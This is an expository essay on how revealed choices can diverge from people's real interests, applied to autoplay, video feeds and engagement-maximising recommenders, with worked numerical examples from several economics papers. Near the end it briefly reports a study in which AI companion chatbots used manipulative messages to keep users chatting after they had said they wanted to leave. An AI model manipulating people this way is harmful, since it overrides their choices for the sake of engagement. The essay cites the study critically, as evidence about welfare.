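In *How are Preferences Revealed?*, Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2008) distinguish the preferences that fit a person's behaviour from her normative preferences, which represent her actual interests. They list five conditions that tend to make the two differ: passive choice, complexity, limited personal experience, marketing by third parties, and delayed consequences. An analyst can turn this list into a rule by giving less weight to choices made under these conditions.

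Beshears and colleagues draw their evidence mostly from personal finance. At four companies where new employees had to sign up for the retirement savings plan, between 25% and 43% had joined after six months. When the same companies enrolled people automatically and let them opt out, participation was between 86% and 96%. To show the effect of experience, they cite a finding that people with new credit cards pay four times as much in fees as people who have had theirs for at least four years. They infer that most newcomers who pay a $30 late fee do so because they haven't learned to avoid it, not because paying late is worth $30 to them.

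They explain the problem of delay with a short calculation that also applies to the viewer. Suppose that by stopping on time she gives up 4 units of enjoyment tonight and gains 6 units of benefit tomorrow, and that she gives half weight to anything after the current day. The day before, both amounts are in the future, so she values stopping at half of 6 minus half of 4, or 1, and plans to stop. On the night itself, only the benefit is in the future, so she values stopping at 3 minus 4, or −1, and keeps watching.

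The list applies to feeds unevenly:

| Condition | In a feed |
|---|---|
| Passive choice | Present with autoplay on, because the videos continue unless she acts |
| Complexity | Slight for staying or swiping, greater for finding and understanding the settings |
| Limited experience | Slight for enjoyment, since she soon finds out whether a video is any good, but greater for slow effects on sleep or mood |
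| Marketing | Present in notifications, and in titles and images designed to attract clicks |
| Delayed consequences | Present at night, when the pleasure comes now and the tiredness tomorrow |

Three of the five warning signs clearly apply to the viewer's late nights, and perhaps none apply to someone who picks a familiar film on a free afternoon. But a warning sign is only a reason for doubt, so the late nights may still be best for her, and the list gives no way to find out.

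Beshears and colleagues therefore suggest several ways to estimate normative preferences, none of which they consider ideal. One is to require an active decision. A company gave new employees 30 days to say whether they wanted to join its savings plan, and about 95% answered. The share who joined was between the usual rates when employees have to sign up and when they are enrolled automatically, slightly closer to the latter. An app could similarly ask viewers after half an hour whether they want to continue. But both approaches need a default for people who don't answer. The company left the other 5% out of its plan, and the app would have to either stop or play the next video.

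They also recommend giving more weight to experienced people's choices, on the grounds that choices usually improve with practice when the environment stays the same. But a feed changes as it learns about the user, and people who found it bad for them may have left. Averaging many people's choices is another option, but it cancels out errors only if they point in different directions, and autoplay mostly pushes people towards watching more.

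### Inferring a false belief from a bet

An analyst can sometimes identify the mistake itself. Kőszegi and Rabin, in *Mistakes in Choice-Based Welfare Analysis*, imagine a person who has just seen a fair coin land heads three times. For the next flip, she can take a bet that pays $120 for heads and $90 for tails, or one that pays $85 for heads and $120 for tails. She takes the second, although it pays $2.50 less on average. After three tails she makes the opposite bet. The obvious explanation is the gambler's fallacy, the belief that tails is due after a run of heads.

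Knowing her mistake helps us work out what she likes. After three heads, she wrongly thinks tails is more likely. She would rather have four apples if the coin lands heads and four oranges if it lands tails than five oranges for heads and five apples for tails. She is giving up a piece of fruit to get oranges if the coin lands tails, so she must like oranges better.

*Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences* (Köszegi and Rabin, 2008) applies the same idea to people's beliefs about their own behaviour. Before the viewer opens the app, we could let her choose whether to be paid $1 for stopping by half past nine or for continuing. If every evening she chooses to be paid for stopping and then continues, she has probably misjudged what she will do. The payment has to be too small to change her behaviour.

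The test is less clear if she sometimes stops. She may then bet on stopping to give herself an extra reason to do it, even if she knows she will usually fail. Köszegi and Rabin say they have found no way to measure beliefs in such cases.

Even when we know that someone made a mistake, we may not know which of their choices to count. Köszegi and Rabin describe a pregnant woman who expects, and would choose, to give birth without an anaesthetic, but takes one when the time comes. Her later choice is the better guide if she failed to imagine the pain, which they call projection bias, but her earlier choice is better if she overestimated her self-control. Similarly, at nine o'clock the viewer may underestimate either how good the videos will be or how hard it will be to stop.

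We may be able to distinguish projection bias from overconfidence about self-control, because projection bias makes people's predictions depend on how they feel when they make them. In an experiment that Kőszegi and Rabin cite, long-term heroin users paid significantly less for a future dose of a substitute drug if they were satiated when they decided than if they were craving, although the dose would come in the same circumstances. We could ask the viewer to bet on whether she will stop watching tomorrow night, once at breakfast and once in the middle of a video. If she bets at breakfast that she will stop and bets during the video that she will continue, projection bias is the more likely explanation, since overconfidence about self-control would not by itself make her bets differ.

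### Modelling how the display affects the choice

If we knew exactly how a display turns preferences into choices, we could infer the preferences from the choices. The same click supports different conclusions under different models of how users choose. Suppose a user plays the third video in a list. If she takes the first one that is good enough, the first two were not good enough, and we learn nothing about the fourth. If she compares the whole list, she prefers the third to all the others, including the fourth.

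More data can help. Rubinstein and Salant show that if someone takes the first satisfactory option on a list, we can find every option she considers satisfactory by collecting her choices from every ordering of the list, as long as at least one option satisfies her.

They also analyse a two-stage procedure that Paola Manzini and Marco Mariotti studied. Someone choosing a hotel, for example, first rules out any that has fewer stars and a higher price than another, then picks her favourite from the rest. This procedure can also explain why the user picked the recipe from a page with a recipe, a football clip and a news report, but picked the news when the football clip was missing. When the football clip is there, she first rules out the news, perhaps because she never bothers with news when there is football. She then picks the recipe because she likes it better than the football clip. Without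 the football clip, she doesn't rule out the news, and she likes it better than the recipe.

If this model is right, she will never pick the news from any page that includes the football clip, and we can test this. The model also ranks the news above the recipe in its second stage, whereas the limited-attention model and P* left that pair unranked.

However, the model does not show whether she would have been better off with the news on the full page. If she ruled it out for a good reason, as she might rule out a hotel that is both worse and more expensive than another, then the recipe was the right choice. If she ruled it out through a careless shortcut, she may have missed the item she would have liked best.

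In *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, Goldin and Reck (2018) object to relying on a full model of behaviour because competing models often fit the same choices but imply different things about welfare. They add that in some cases even a full model isn't enough to recover preferences.

### Counting people whom autoplay does not move

Goldin and Reck's own method, published in 2020, needs only weak assumptions about why a frame affects people. Suppose a platform turns autoplay off for a random half of its users and on for the other half. After 30 minutes, 30% of users with autoplay off are still watching, compared with 70% of those with it on.

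Write these shares as Y(0) and Y(1), and suppose that autoplay never makes anyone stop. Then there are only three kinds of user:

- **People who go on either way:** they are the only ones who go on with autoplay off, so their share is Y(0), or 30%.
- **People who stop either way:** they are the only ones who stop with autoplay on, so their share is 1 − Y(1), or 30%.
- **People whom autoplay moves:** they make up the remaining Y(1) − Y(0), or 40%.

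Among those whom autoplay does not move, the share who prefer to go on is therefore

Y(0) / (Y(0) + 1 − Y(1)) = 0.30 / 0.60 = 50%.

The platform has to observe each person only once, and it never needs to know which users autoplay moves.

The calculation rests on four assumptions. The platform must assign the settings at random, or in some other way unrelated to how people would choose. Autoplay must not change what people prefer, which rules out users like the one who enjoys gossip videos only if the app starts them. People who do the same thing under both settings must be doing what they prefer, which is false of someone who keeps watching either way because she always underestimates how tired she will be tomorrow. Finally, autoplay must push everyone it affects in the same direction.

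With these numbers, the conclusion depends entirely on the last assumption. If some people find autoplay so irritating that they stop only when it is on, autoplay could be changing everyone's choice. Perhaps 70% of users keep watching only with autoplay on, and the other 30% keep watching only with it off. Nobody would then choose consistently, and any share of users, from none to all, could prefer to keep watching.

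Even if we accept all four assumptions, we still do not know what the 40% of users whose choice depends on autoplay would prefer. The share of all users who want to go on could be anywhere from 30%, if everyone in this group prefers to stop, to 70%, if everyone in it prefers to go on. It is 50% only if the group has the same mix of preferences as other users.

Goldin and Reck found reason in their data on retirement saving to doubt that people affected by a default have the same preferences as everyone else. At one large American firm, 49.1% of employees joined the plan when they had to sign up and 85.9% when enrolment was automatic. The formula implies that the default did not affect 63.2% of employees, and that 77.7% of these wanted to be in the plan. But when employees were grouped by pay, age, sex and race, the groups that the default affected more also seemed less keen on joining. After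 adjusting for these differences, Goldin and Reck estimated that 71% of the employees affected by the default wanted to join. The estimate was 56% when they instead used a model in which people override a default only if doing so matters enough to them.

In that second model, if stopping a feed takes little effort, autoplay keeps people watching only when it makes little difference to them whether they stop, so a wrong guess about them does little harm. If stopping takes a lot of effort, perhaps because they are tired, autoplay may also keep people watching who have good reason to stop.

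Goldin and Reck suggest learning about such people by changing how strongly the frame affects them without changing what they want. Suppose the platform repeats the experiment with larger buttons for both stopping and continuing. Now 35% go on with autoplay off and 50% go on with it on:

| | Ordinary buttons | Larger buttons |
|---|---|---|
| Go on either way | 30% | 35% |
| Stop either way | 30% | 50% |
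| Moved by autoplay | 40% | 15% |

With the larger buttons, autoplay stops influencing 25% of users. Of all users, 5% are in this group and go on, while 20% are in it and stop, so four-fifths of the group prefer to stop. This narrows the possible share of all users who want to go on from 30–70% to 35–50%. A platform that runs experiments on its interface could collect this kind of evidence routinely, but it would have to assume that the buttons changed only how easily people could act on their preferences.

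### Asking people how they feel

All these methods start from behaviour, but Kőszegi and Rabin argue that behaviour alone can never establish what makes someone better off. A person might be happiest with no sweets in the house, yet keep them because getting rid of them would mean admitting that she cannot resist them. Someone who wrongly expects to resist them would also keep them. Likewise, one user may keep a video app because deleting it would feel like a defeat, and another because she thinks she will stop on time tonight. We may need to ask users why they keep the app to tell these cases apart.

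In 1997, Daniel Kahneman, Peter Wakker and Rakesh Sarin proposed returning to an older idea of utility as how good or bad an experience feels while it lasts. They called this experienced utility, to distinguish it from the decision utility that economists infer from choices. Their method is to rate feelings from moment to moment and add up the ratings over time. Suppose the viewer's extra 90 minutes make her feel better by 2 points an hour, a gain of 3. If tiredness then makes her feel worse by half a point an hour through eight hours of work, she loses 4 and ends up 1 point worse off.

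This sum is valid only if her ratings mean the same thing at night as at work and she cares only about how she feels. People seem to care about other things too when they choose. In 2012, Daniel Benjamin and co-authors gave survey respondents hypothetical decisions, such as one between a job with higher pay and a job that allowed more sleep. They asked which option people would choose and which they thought would make them happier. The two answers usually agreed, but differed in systematic ways. Effects that people expected besides their own happiness, such as those on their sense of purpose and their family's happiness, helped to explain what they would choose.

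The disagreements do not show which answer is the better measure of welfare. Someone who supports her family by taking the job with less sleep may be making a mistake, or she may care about more than her own happiness. The comparison also uses people's predictions of their happiness, so it would miss any errors in them.

Beshears and colleagues think economists should consider what people say without taking it at face value. They cite figures that 70% of American smokers say they want to quit, and that 41% had stopped for at least a day in the past year while trying to quit. They also point out that researchers can ask people about a decision when they aren't making it. A diner can say four hours before a meal how many courses she intends to eat, and a viewer can say in the morning when she intends to stop watching.

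Such answers also depend on context. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) note in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* that people judging how satisfied they are with their lives give more weight to whatever they happen to be thinking about. A viewer might therefore rate her evening lower after a question about sleep than after one about her favourite videos.

### The case against looking for a true preference

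Infante and colleagues use this kind of dependence on context to argue against searching for true preferences at all. They criticise what Hausman calls preference purification, a method that treats inconsistent choices as mistakes and tries to reconstruct what the person would have chosen with full attention, complete information, unlimited reasoning ability and complete self-control. In their view, this method models a person as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside an error-prone psychological shell.

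In one experiment, students who had just received a coffee mug typically wanted $7.12 to give it up, while students who could choose between a mug and money valued it at $3.12. The difference looks irrational, but it does not show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low. In another experiment, workers chose snacks for delivery a week later. They were more likely to choose unhealthy ones in the late afternoon, when they were probably hungrier, than after lunch. This experiment also does not show which time of day revealed their true preference.

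Psychologists can explain such choices without mentioning true preferences. Hunger draws attention to how filling a snack is, which affects how much that quality counts in the choice. Infante and colleagues argue that calling one pattern of attention correct adds nothing to the explanation. To identify true preferences, economists would also have to define correct reasoning, and even perfect reasoning might not produce a single ranking of the options.

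They accept that some choices are plainly mistakes. If energy suppliers sell exactly the same product under different tariffs, a customer who picks a more expensive one has made an error, because the tariffs can be objectively ranked by price. The gambler's fallacy seems to be the same kind of mistake, and so does a viewer's belief that she has been watching for 40 minutes when it has been 75. But if she knows the time and prefers another hour of videos to an hour of sleep, there is no objective ranking to check her choice against.

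Goldin and Reck assume that each of the 40% whose choice depends on autoplay has a definite preference for stopping or continuing, even though the data don't reveal it. If Infante and colleagues are right, some of these people may have no such preference. Goldin and Reck allow for this view, and say that anyone who holds it should use only the estimate for people who choose consistently.

Hausman replied with the case of Joe, who chooses cake or fruit depending on how a cafeteria displays them. If Joe is generally concerned about his health and deeply regrets his occasional binges, we can infer that health matters more to him than sweets, without imagining a rational agent inside him. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) answer in *'On the Econ within'* that Joe may also value small pleasures and spontaneity. He regrets the cake when he looks in the mirror, but if he had brought too little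 money for cake, he might have regretted having to eat the fruit. As with the viewer, asking Joe which choice should count would not settle the matter.

Hausman also suggested running experiments that present the options without bias. Infante and colleagues object that even simple ways of asking people what they prefer can produce conflicting answers. For some pairs of options, people choose one when they compare the two directly but put a higher price on the other when they consider each separately, and neither method is obviously biased.

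*The Econ within or the Econ above* offers a different defence, based on structural rationality (whether a person's attitudes fit together) instead of procedural rationality (whether she reasons well). On this account, a purified preference could be the one she would have if her attitudes were coherent, so it need not come from a hidden reasoner. This seems to answer the objection about an inner agent, but the viewer could become coherent either by keeping to her plan or by no longer making it, and we would still need a reason to favour one.

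Infante and colleagues' arguments are strongest where a choice depends on how someone weighs things that matter to her. Regret is still some evidence of how she weighs them, especially if it is frequent and lasting. A user who regrets her late nights in nearly every setting differs from one who regrets them only when somebody asks about sleep. Joe's case shows why we should also look for regret about stopping.

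### What opportunity would mean in a ranked feed

Sugden would judge economic arrangements by what they allow people to get, without first working out what people truly prefer. He holds that more opportunity is good for a person even if what she wants changes from hour to hour. Collins, in *Robert Sugden's The Community of Advantage*, describes Sugden's aim as replacing utilitarianism with contractarianism as the moral basis of economics. A utilitarian advises a planner who wants to make people as well off as possible, while a contractarian looks for arrangements that each person could accept as in her own interest. Thoma finds Sugden's critique of behavioural welfare economics powerful.

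His proposal also leads to a different answer to a puzzle that Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler raised about cafeterias. The order of the food affects what customers take, so the director cannot use their choices to decide how to arrange it. Sunstein and Thaler conclude that the only reasonable course is to arrange it the way she thinks is best for the customers. A company that ranks a feed is in much the same position. Someone who cared about opportunity could suggest letting users choose the arrangement.

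Suppose an app that ranks its feed by predicted watch time adds a second feed of accounts the viewer follows. She has more opportunity than before, because she keeps her old options and gains new ones. If the app replaces one feed with the other, she gains some options and loses others, and we may not be able to use the criterion to decide which feed is better. A switch for autoplay gives her more opportunity than having it permanently on or off. But the switch's starting position doesn't change what she can get, so the criterion is of little help in choosing the default.

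We also have to decide when an option counts as available. A platform may hold millions of videos, but a viewer can choose only those she can find. If search works badly, or her settings reset every week, many of her options exist only in theory. A regulator or researcher could check how many steps it takes to stop a video, change the ranking or find something the system did not recommend, without deciding how long she should watch.

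The main objection is that more options can leave people worse off. Kőszegi and Rabin discuss someone who would be content with an apple if it were the only option, but who takes sweets when both are available and is worse off. An endless feed may affect the viewer in the same way. The app could offer her a lock that closes it at half past nine. This would give her a new option at nine, but if she used it, she would have fewer options at ten, when she may want to keep watching. To say whether the lock increases her opportunity overall, we would have to compare what she can do at nine with what she can do at ten, which raises again the conflict between her plan and her later choice.

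Extra options can also discourage people from choosing at all. Beshears and colleagues report that each additional ten funds in a retirement plan was associated with a drop of 1.5 to 2 percentage points in participation. If a longer settings page has the same effect, more viewers will stay with the platform's defaults. By Sugden's criterion, they would still have gained, because they could have changed those defaults.

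## Modelling how engagement and utility come apart

Suppose we side with the viewer's plan when it conflicts with her later choice. A company that wanted only what is good for her could still get it wrong, because it sees how long she stayed but not how much the visit benefited her. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022; published in *Management Science* in 2024) models this problem mathematically. It compares the company to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of potato chips. The host assumes the guest wants more and refills the bowl, when the guest may have been hoping that someone would take it away.

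### Two systems and four numbers

In the model, a user watches a feed one item at a time, and two systems determine whether she continues. System 1 is impulsive and reacts only to the item she has just seen. If the item appeals to system 1, she moves on to the next without considering whether to leave. Otherwise system 2, which is forward-looking, decides based on what she is likely to get from the rest of the visit. System 2 also decides whether she opens the app.

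Four numbers determine how a visit goes:

- v, the value of the content, is the average benefit of an item while she still wants to watch.
- W is what she would gain by spending the same time on something else.
- q, the span, is the chance after each item that she still wants more.
- p, the moreishness, is the chance that an item makes her go on by impulse.

At the start of a visit she wants each item, and gains v − W from it on average. This lasts for 1/(1 − q) items on average, so with q = 0.8 she has had enough after five. Impulse makes no difference up to this point, because she would have continued anyway. From then on the items bring her nothing, but she keeps watching for as long as each one triggers the next. The chance that she watches at least one unwanted item is p, the chance that she watches at least two is p², and so on, which adds up to an average of p/(1 − p) items. Each costs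 her W. For a user who takes part, therefore:

expected utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

If the first formula gives a negative number, she foresees this and stays away, so her utility and session length are both zero.

Take v = 3 and W = 1. A wanted item then leaves her 2 units better off than the alternative would, and an unwanted one leaves her 1 unit worse off. With q = 0.8, the results are:

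| Moreishness (p) | Average session | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 items | 10 |
| 1/2 | 6 items | 9 |
| 5/6 | 10 items | 5 |
| 10/11 | 15 items | 0 |
| Above 10/11 | None | 0, because she stays away |

If a company made this feed steadily more moreish, sessions would triple in length, and then the user would suddenly quit, or go "cold turkey", as Kleinberg and colleagues put it. They prove that if a company can change only p, the value that maximises session length always leaves the user with zero utility. This is because sessions keep getting longer until she quits, so they are longest when she is about to quit.

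Users whose time is worth more elsewhere quit sooner. If a user's time elsewhere is worth 2 units per item instead of 1, she leaves once p passes 5/7, when her sessions average only 7.5 items. A company that averages over its remaining users may therefore miss the damage, and Kleinberg and colleagues suggest also tracking how many people still come. Tracking return visits may help too, although *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) reports that people came back sooner after longer sessions, which could be simply because keen users both stay longer and return sooner.

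### Sessions that look the same

For example, two feeds with v = 3 and W = 1 can both have sessions that average 10 items. On the first, q is 0.9 and p is 0, so the user wants all 10 items and her utility is 20. On the second, q is 0.8 and p is 5/6, so she wants only five of the 10 and her utility is 5.

A company could tell these two feeds apart by looking at the distribution of session lengths, not just the average. One session in ten ends after a single item when q is 0.9 and p is 0, but only one in 30 does when q is 0.8 and p is 5/6. However, even a full record of session lengths cannot distinguish every pair of feeds. Each session consists of a wanted stretch governed by q and an unwanted stretch governed by p, and the log contains only their total length. Swapping p and q does not change the distribution of that total.

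For example, with q = 0.9 and p = 0.8, sessions average 14 items and utility is 16. Swapping the values to q = 0.8 and p = 0.9 leaves the distribution of session lengths unchanged but lowers utility to 1. If these are two versions of an app, an experiment that measures only session length cannot show which is better.

### When the most engaging content is also the best

A company can't set p, q and v directly. It selects items by features it can observe, such as topic or length, and each selection comes with some combination of the three. Kleinberg and colleagues call the set of available combinations the content manifold. They prove in Theorem 4.1 that if no combination maximises both session length and utility, the one that maximises session length must either be more moreish than the one that maximises utility, or have a longer span and a lower value per item.

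To see why, suppose the most engaging content is no more moreish than the best content. The unwanted part of the session is then no longer than it would be with the best content, so the extra length must come from a longer span. The user therefore wants more items and wastes no more time afterwards, so she can be worse off only if each item is worth less to her.

This second kind of failure can occur even when the user never acts on impulse and has good reason to continue at every point. Suppose a concise set of videos teaches someone to mend a tap in two items on average (q = 0.5), each worth 7 units to her. A long-winded series takes ten items (q = 0.9), each worth 2. With W = 1 and p = 0, her utility is 12 from the concise set and 10 from the series, but the series produces the longer session.

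The theorem also does not imply that moreishness is always bad, since content that is hard to leave may also be more enjoyable. Suppose that q is 0.8 and that value rises with moreishness, so that v = 3 + 0.8p. Raising p from 0 to 0.5 then increases utility from 10 to 11 and lengthens sessions from five items to six. Beyond that point utility falls, reaching zero when p is about 0.93 and sessions average nearly 19 items. A company that tested only small values of p would correctly find that longer sessions went with higher utility, but it would be wrong to assume that this held for larger values.

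Theorem 4.2 gives conditions under which maximising session length does little harm. No content may be very moreish, and all content must have similar value. If p never exceeds α, and v always stays within β of some value v₀, the user loses at most

2β × (session length with the best content) + α(v₀ + β)/(1 − α).

The 2β term is the largest possible gap in value between two items. The other term bounds the loss from impulse. Content that lengthens the session can shorten the wanted stretch only if it lengthens the unwanted stretch by more, and the unwanted stretch averages at most α/(1 − α) items. When an unwanted item replaces a wanted one, the user loses the wanted item's whole value, at most v₀ + β.

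With α and β both 0.1, v₀ = 3, W = 1 and a best session of 10 items, the loss is at most 2.3 out of roughly 20. If α is 5/6, the second term alone is 15.5, and the guarantee is of little use. So a company can defend session length as its objective if it has reason to believe that its content is seldom moreish, but it can't learn this from session lengths.

### What surveys and breaks could add

Kleinberg and colleagues suggest asking a sample of users what they got out of a session, then comparing the answers by session length. Their Theorem 5.1 describes the pattern to expect:

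- If q is greater than p, utility eventually rises with session length. If v is also more than 2W, it rises throughout.
- If q is less than p, utility eventually falls with session length. If v is also less than 2W, it falls throughout.
- If q and p are equal, utility rises with session length when v is more than 2W and falls when v is less than 2W.

When q and p are equal, on average half of any additional items fall in the part of the session the user wanted, so each one adds an average of v/2 to her utility and subtracts W. Very long sessions happen mostly because the user stayed interested if q is greater than p, and mostly because she couldn't stop if p is greater.

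This is enough to separate the two feeds with identical session lengths. From the formula in the proof, with v = 3 and W = 1, average utility is as follows:

| Length of session | q = 0.9, p = 0.8 | q = 0.8, p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 item | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 9 items | 8.3 | 3.7 |
| 20 items | 22.3 | 0.7 |
| 30 items | 38.7 | −5.7 |

The survey has to measure what the user gave up as well as what she enjoyed. If she rates only the videos and leaves out W, her ratings will rise with session length on both feeds. Pooling users can also mislead. If the people who value the content most have the longest sessions, ratings may rise with session length across the sample even though each person's longest sessions are her worst.

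Break reminders offer another test, since a feed is probably moreish if many users leave when a break appears. Kleinberg and colleagues show that when a feed mixes several kinds of content at random, its p, q and v are weighted averages of those for each kind. A break counts as an item that has little value, seldom triggers an impulse and does not satisfy the wish for content. Suppose one item in ten is a break with v = 0, p = 0 and q = 1. On the feed with q = 0.8 and p = 5/6, sessions shrink from 10 items to 8.6, including breaks, and utility rises from 5 to 6.4. On the feed with q = 0.9 and p = 0, utility falls from 20 to 18.9.

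### Feeds that respond to their users

That calculation assumes that the rest of the feed stays the same. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) reports a field experiment on a large short-video platform, with a campaign that worked differently. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform promoted videos in which celebrities urged users to go to sleep. The campaign raised late-night use by 14.75% and overall use by 2.18% among the randomly chosen users in it, and their use stayed higher for weeks after it ended.

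Luo and colleagues explain that the reminders got users to respond to celebrity videos, which the recommender had been showing some of them too rarely. The recommender learned from these responses and showed them more of these videos. The reminders were quite unlike the dull breaks in the model, so the result does not refute the reasoning about breaks, but it does show that a company can't treat an intervention as separate from the recommender that learns from it.

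Luo and colleagues also interpret the change as a better match between users and content, because it met a demand that the recommender had missed. But late-night use could also have risen because the recommender had found videos that were harder to stop watching. Kleinberg and colleagues describe this ambiguity.

The model also assumes that items are independent, so nothing in one video affects the value of the next. That is doubtful too. Large-scale user data in *Unveiling and Simulating Short-Video Addiction Behaviors via Economic Addiction Theory* (2026) suggest that showing people similar content is a main cause of fatigue. Kleinberg and colleagues partly allow for this in a variant where each item is worth a fixed fraction of the one before. Session length still rises with moreishness, but with repeated sudden drops, which occur because a user who expects to get stuck plans to leave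 earlier.

Users can try to teach a feed that learns from their behaviour. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) models users with a forward-looking system that decides whether to play an item and an impulsive system that determines how long they stay with it. For example, a person may want calm music while she works but also love a singer whose songs distract her. She listens to the singer for longer, so a recommender that maximises listening time plays the singer unless she refuses those songs.

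Suppose a distracting song is worth 2.7 units to her and a calm one 3. If she refuses the distracting song, she gives up 2.7 units now to gain 0.3 on each later song. When other users' behaviour has pushed the recommender strongly towards the singer, refusing is worthwhile only if she looks more than ten songs ahead. If she is more short-sighted, she plays whatever comes, and her behaviour confirms the recommender's choice.

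Shirali finds that a signal that takes a little effort, such as an extra click to show disinterest, would make this easier. If she would listen to the singer twice as long as to calm music, and the click lowers her utility by 0.1, she needs to look only about six songs ahead. Shirali assumes that she knows what each kind of item is worth to her, and that the recommender can accurately predict how users like her behave.

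### Choosing among items

In a feed that plays one item after another, the user decides only whether to stay. When she instead picks from several thumbnails, more options give her a better chance of finding something good, but also make it likelier that at least one will catch her on impulse. If each option has an independent 20% chance of catching her, the chance that at least one does is 67% with five options and 89% with ten. Kleinberg and colleagues find that a platform maximising session length tends to offer more options than is best for her, though they also construct a case where it offers fewer.

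Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2024), in *Recommendation and Temptation*, focus on which item a user picks. Her options always include something outside the app. They score each option by a weighted average of its enrichment (its real value to her) and its temptation, and assume that she picks the one with the highest score. They conclude that recommending the most enriching items can fail because perhaps nobody will watch them. One of the three ordered *Lawrence of Arabia* on DVD, returned it unwatched after four months, and finally saw it on a 15-hour flight.

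Suppose enrichment and temptation have equal weight. A documentary with an enrichment of 8 and a temptation of 0 scores 4, and a drama with 5 and 6 scores 5.5. If the user's alternative is scrolling through bad news, with an enrichment of 1 and a temptation of 8, scrolling scores 4.5. She would choose it over the documentary but not over the drama, so the app does better to offer her the drama. If her alternative is studying for an exam, with an enrichment of 9 and a temptation of 1, studying scores 5. She would abandon it for the drama but not for the documentary, so the app should offer her the documentary or nothing. The best recommendation thus depends on what she would otherwise be doing, which the app's log does not contain.

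*Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026), a study based on an experiment at Netflix, reaches a similar result without dividing the user in two. In its model, recommending a title adds a fixed bonus to its appeal but not to its utility. Suppose the bonus is 2 and a viewer's best available film would leave her 1 unit worse off than doing something else. If Netflix recommends it, its appeal rises to 1 and she watches it, so engagement rises while her utility falls. Suppose instead that she would gain 3 from one film and 2 from another. If Netflix recommends the second, its appeal rises to 4 and she watches it. Recommending the first instead would make her 1 unit better off, but engagement would not change, because she watches one film either way.

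The result depends on leaving the bonus out of true utility. If a recommendation appeals to her because it saves her 20 minutes of searching, some of the bonus is a real benefit.

### Whether users see their impulses coming

The sudden exit in the model of Kleinberg and colleagues depends on the user's foresight. She doesn't need to know p or q, but she must correctly estimate the average value of a visit to her, including the part she will regret. If she left her impulses out of that estimate, she would still open the app when p was 0.95. With the other numbers as in the first table, she would watch 24 items on average and lose 9 units per visit. The company would see longer sessions but no fall in visits to indicate that she was worse off.

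Brown (2026), in *Recommended Selves*, cites an experiment in which Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song let people set limits on their phone use that they could not easily override. Although they were not rewarded for it, 78% set binding limits and kept using them into the final weeks, and the experiment reduced screen time by 22 minutes a day, or 16%. People who accept such limits presumably expect to overuse their phones without them. That is evidence of some foresight, but the model requires people to foresee the full extent of the problem, which the experiment does not show.

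### What a defender of the impulsive choice would answer

Kleinberg and colleagues explicitly treat system 2's preferences as the user's true ones. *Decision Making under Dual-System Thinking* (2026) does the same, using a rational system 2 both to describe deliberate thought and to set the standard for good decisions. In the model of engagement, the gap between engagement and utility depends largely on this assumption, because items watched on impulse appeal to system 1 but add nothing to the user's utility.

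A defender of the impulsive choice would object to that zero. Suppose each item watched on impulse gives the user x units of real enjoyment. Her utility is then

(v − W)/(1 − q) + (x − W)p/(1 − p).

Setting x to 0 gives the original formula. With x = 1.5, the feed with q = 0.8 and p = 5/6 is worth 12.5 to her instead of 5, and greater moreishness makes her better off. Whether the extra items harm her therefore depends on whether x is less than W, and the model assumes that it is. The defender could add that plans can also be mistaken, for instance through projection bias, and that Bernheim and Rangel would want evidence of a misunderstanding before discounting either system.

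Brown offers a reason to side with reflection, drawing on the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. We want things, but we also want to have some desires and not others. An addict who hates his craving is, in Frankfurt's phrase, a "passive bystander" when he gives in to it. Similarly, a user who wishes she did not care for clickbait is not fully acting on her own will when she clicks on it. On this view, her plan has authority because she endorses it on reflection, not because she made it earlier.

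Frankfurt's test does not fully support the model, however. The test depends on whether a person endorses a desire, while the model depends on whether she acted on impulse, and a person may endorse an impulse, as when she is glad that a good story can carry her away. Brown also allows that spontaneity may be a form of authenticity, as in children who say what they think without worrying about convention. And Brown is writing about authenticity, which, like Sen's meta-rankings, may not match welfare.

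Evidence about what keeps people engaged can sometimes help settle the size of x. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) describes an experiment in which chatbots used manipulative messages to keep people from leaving a conversation. Every type of message increased engagement compared with a control. Curiosity and anger helped explain the increase, but enjoyment did not, and 75.4% of participants explicitly repeated that they wanted to leave. It would be hard to argue that this extra engagement was worth more to them than whatever they were leaving to do. A comedy clip watched on impulse may be different. To find out, a company would have to ask the viewer whether she enjoyed it and what she would otherwise have done.

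## Checking engagement against other evidence from users

A company can ask a viewer whether she liked a clip, give her time to choose more carefully, or ask her the next day whether she wishes she had stopped watching. It can then compare her answers and choices with what she did in the feed. The comparison should cover the same people and the same items. Otherwise, a gap between clicks and ratings may only mean that people who click a lot differ from people who answer surveys.

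Suppose a user sees 100 videos, 20 of them about politics, and tells us which ones she would like more of:

| | Finished | Wanted, of those finished | Not finished | Wanted, of those not finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All videos | 50 | 35 | 50 | 15 |
| Politics | 10 | 3 | 10 | 6 |
| Everything else | 40 | 32 | 40 | 9 |

Overall, she wants more videos like 70% of those she finished and 30% of those she didn't, so finishing a video is good evidence that she wants more like it. For political videos, the figures are 30% and 60%, so finishing one is evidence that she doesn't want more like it. A company that checked only the overall figures would miss this difference.

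Each kind of comparison has a different limitation. A rating records how a user judges an item, but usually leaves out what else she could have done with the time. A choice made slowly or in advance can show that she wouldn't endorse her quick behaviour on reflection, but we still need a reason to trust the reflective judgment more. If she is asked the next day whether she regrets watching, she can take account of having been tired, but she has to remember the evening and guess how the alternative would have gone. Two measures can also agree and both be wrong, since someone who believes false medical advice may finish the video and rate it highly.

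### Twitter's ranking and what users said they wanted

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, compared what Twitter's algorithm showed users with what they said they wanted to see. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American users. For each user, they collected the first ten tweets that the algorithm, which ranked by predicted engagement, would have shown, and the ten newest tweets from accounts the user followed. Participants saw all the tweets in random order and said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one on Twitter.

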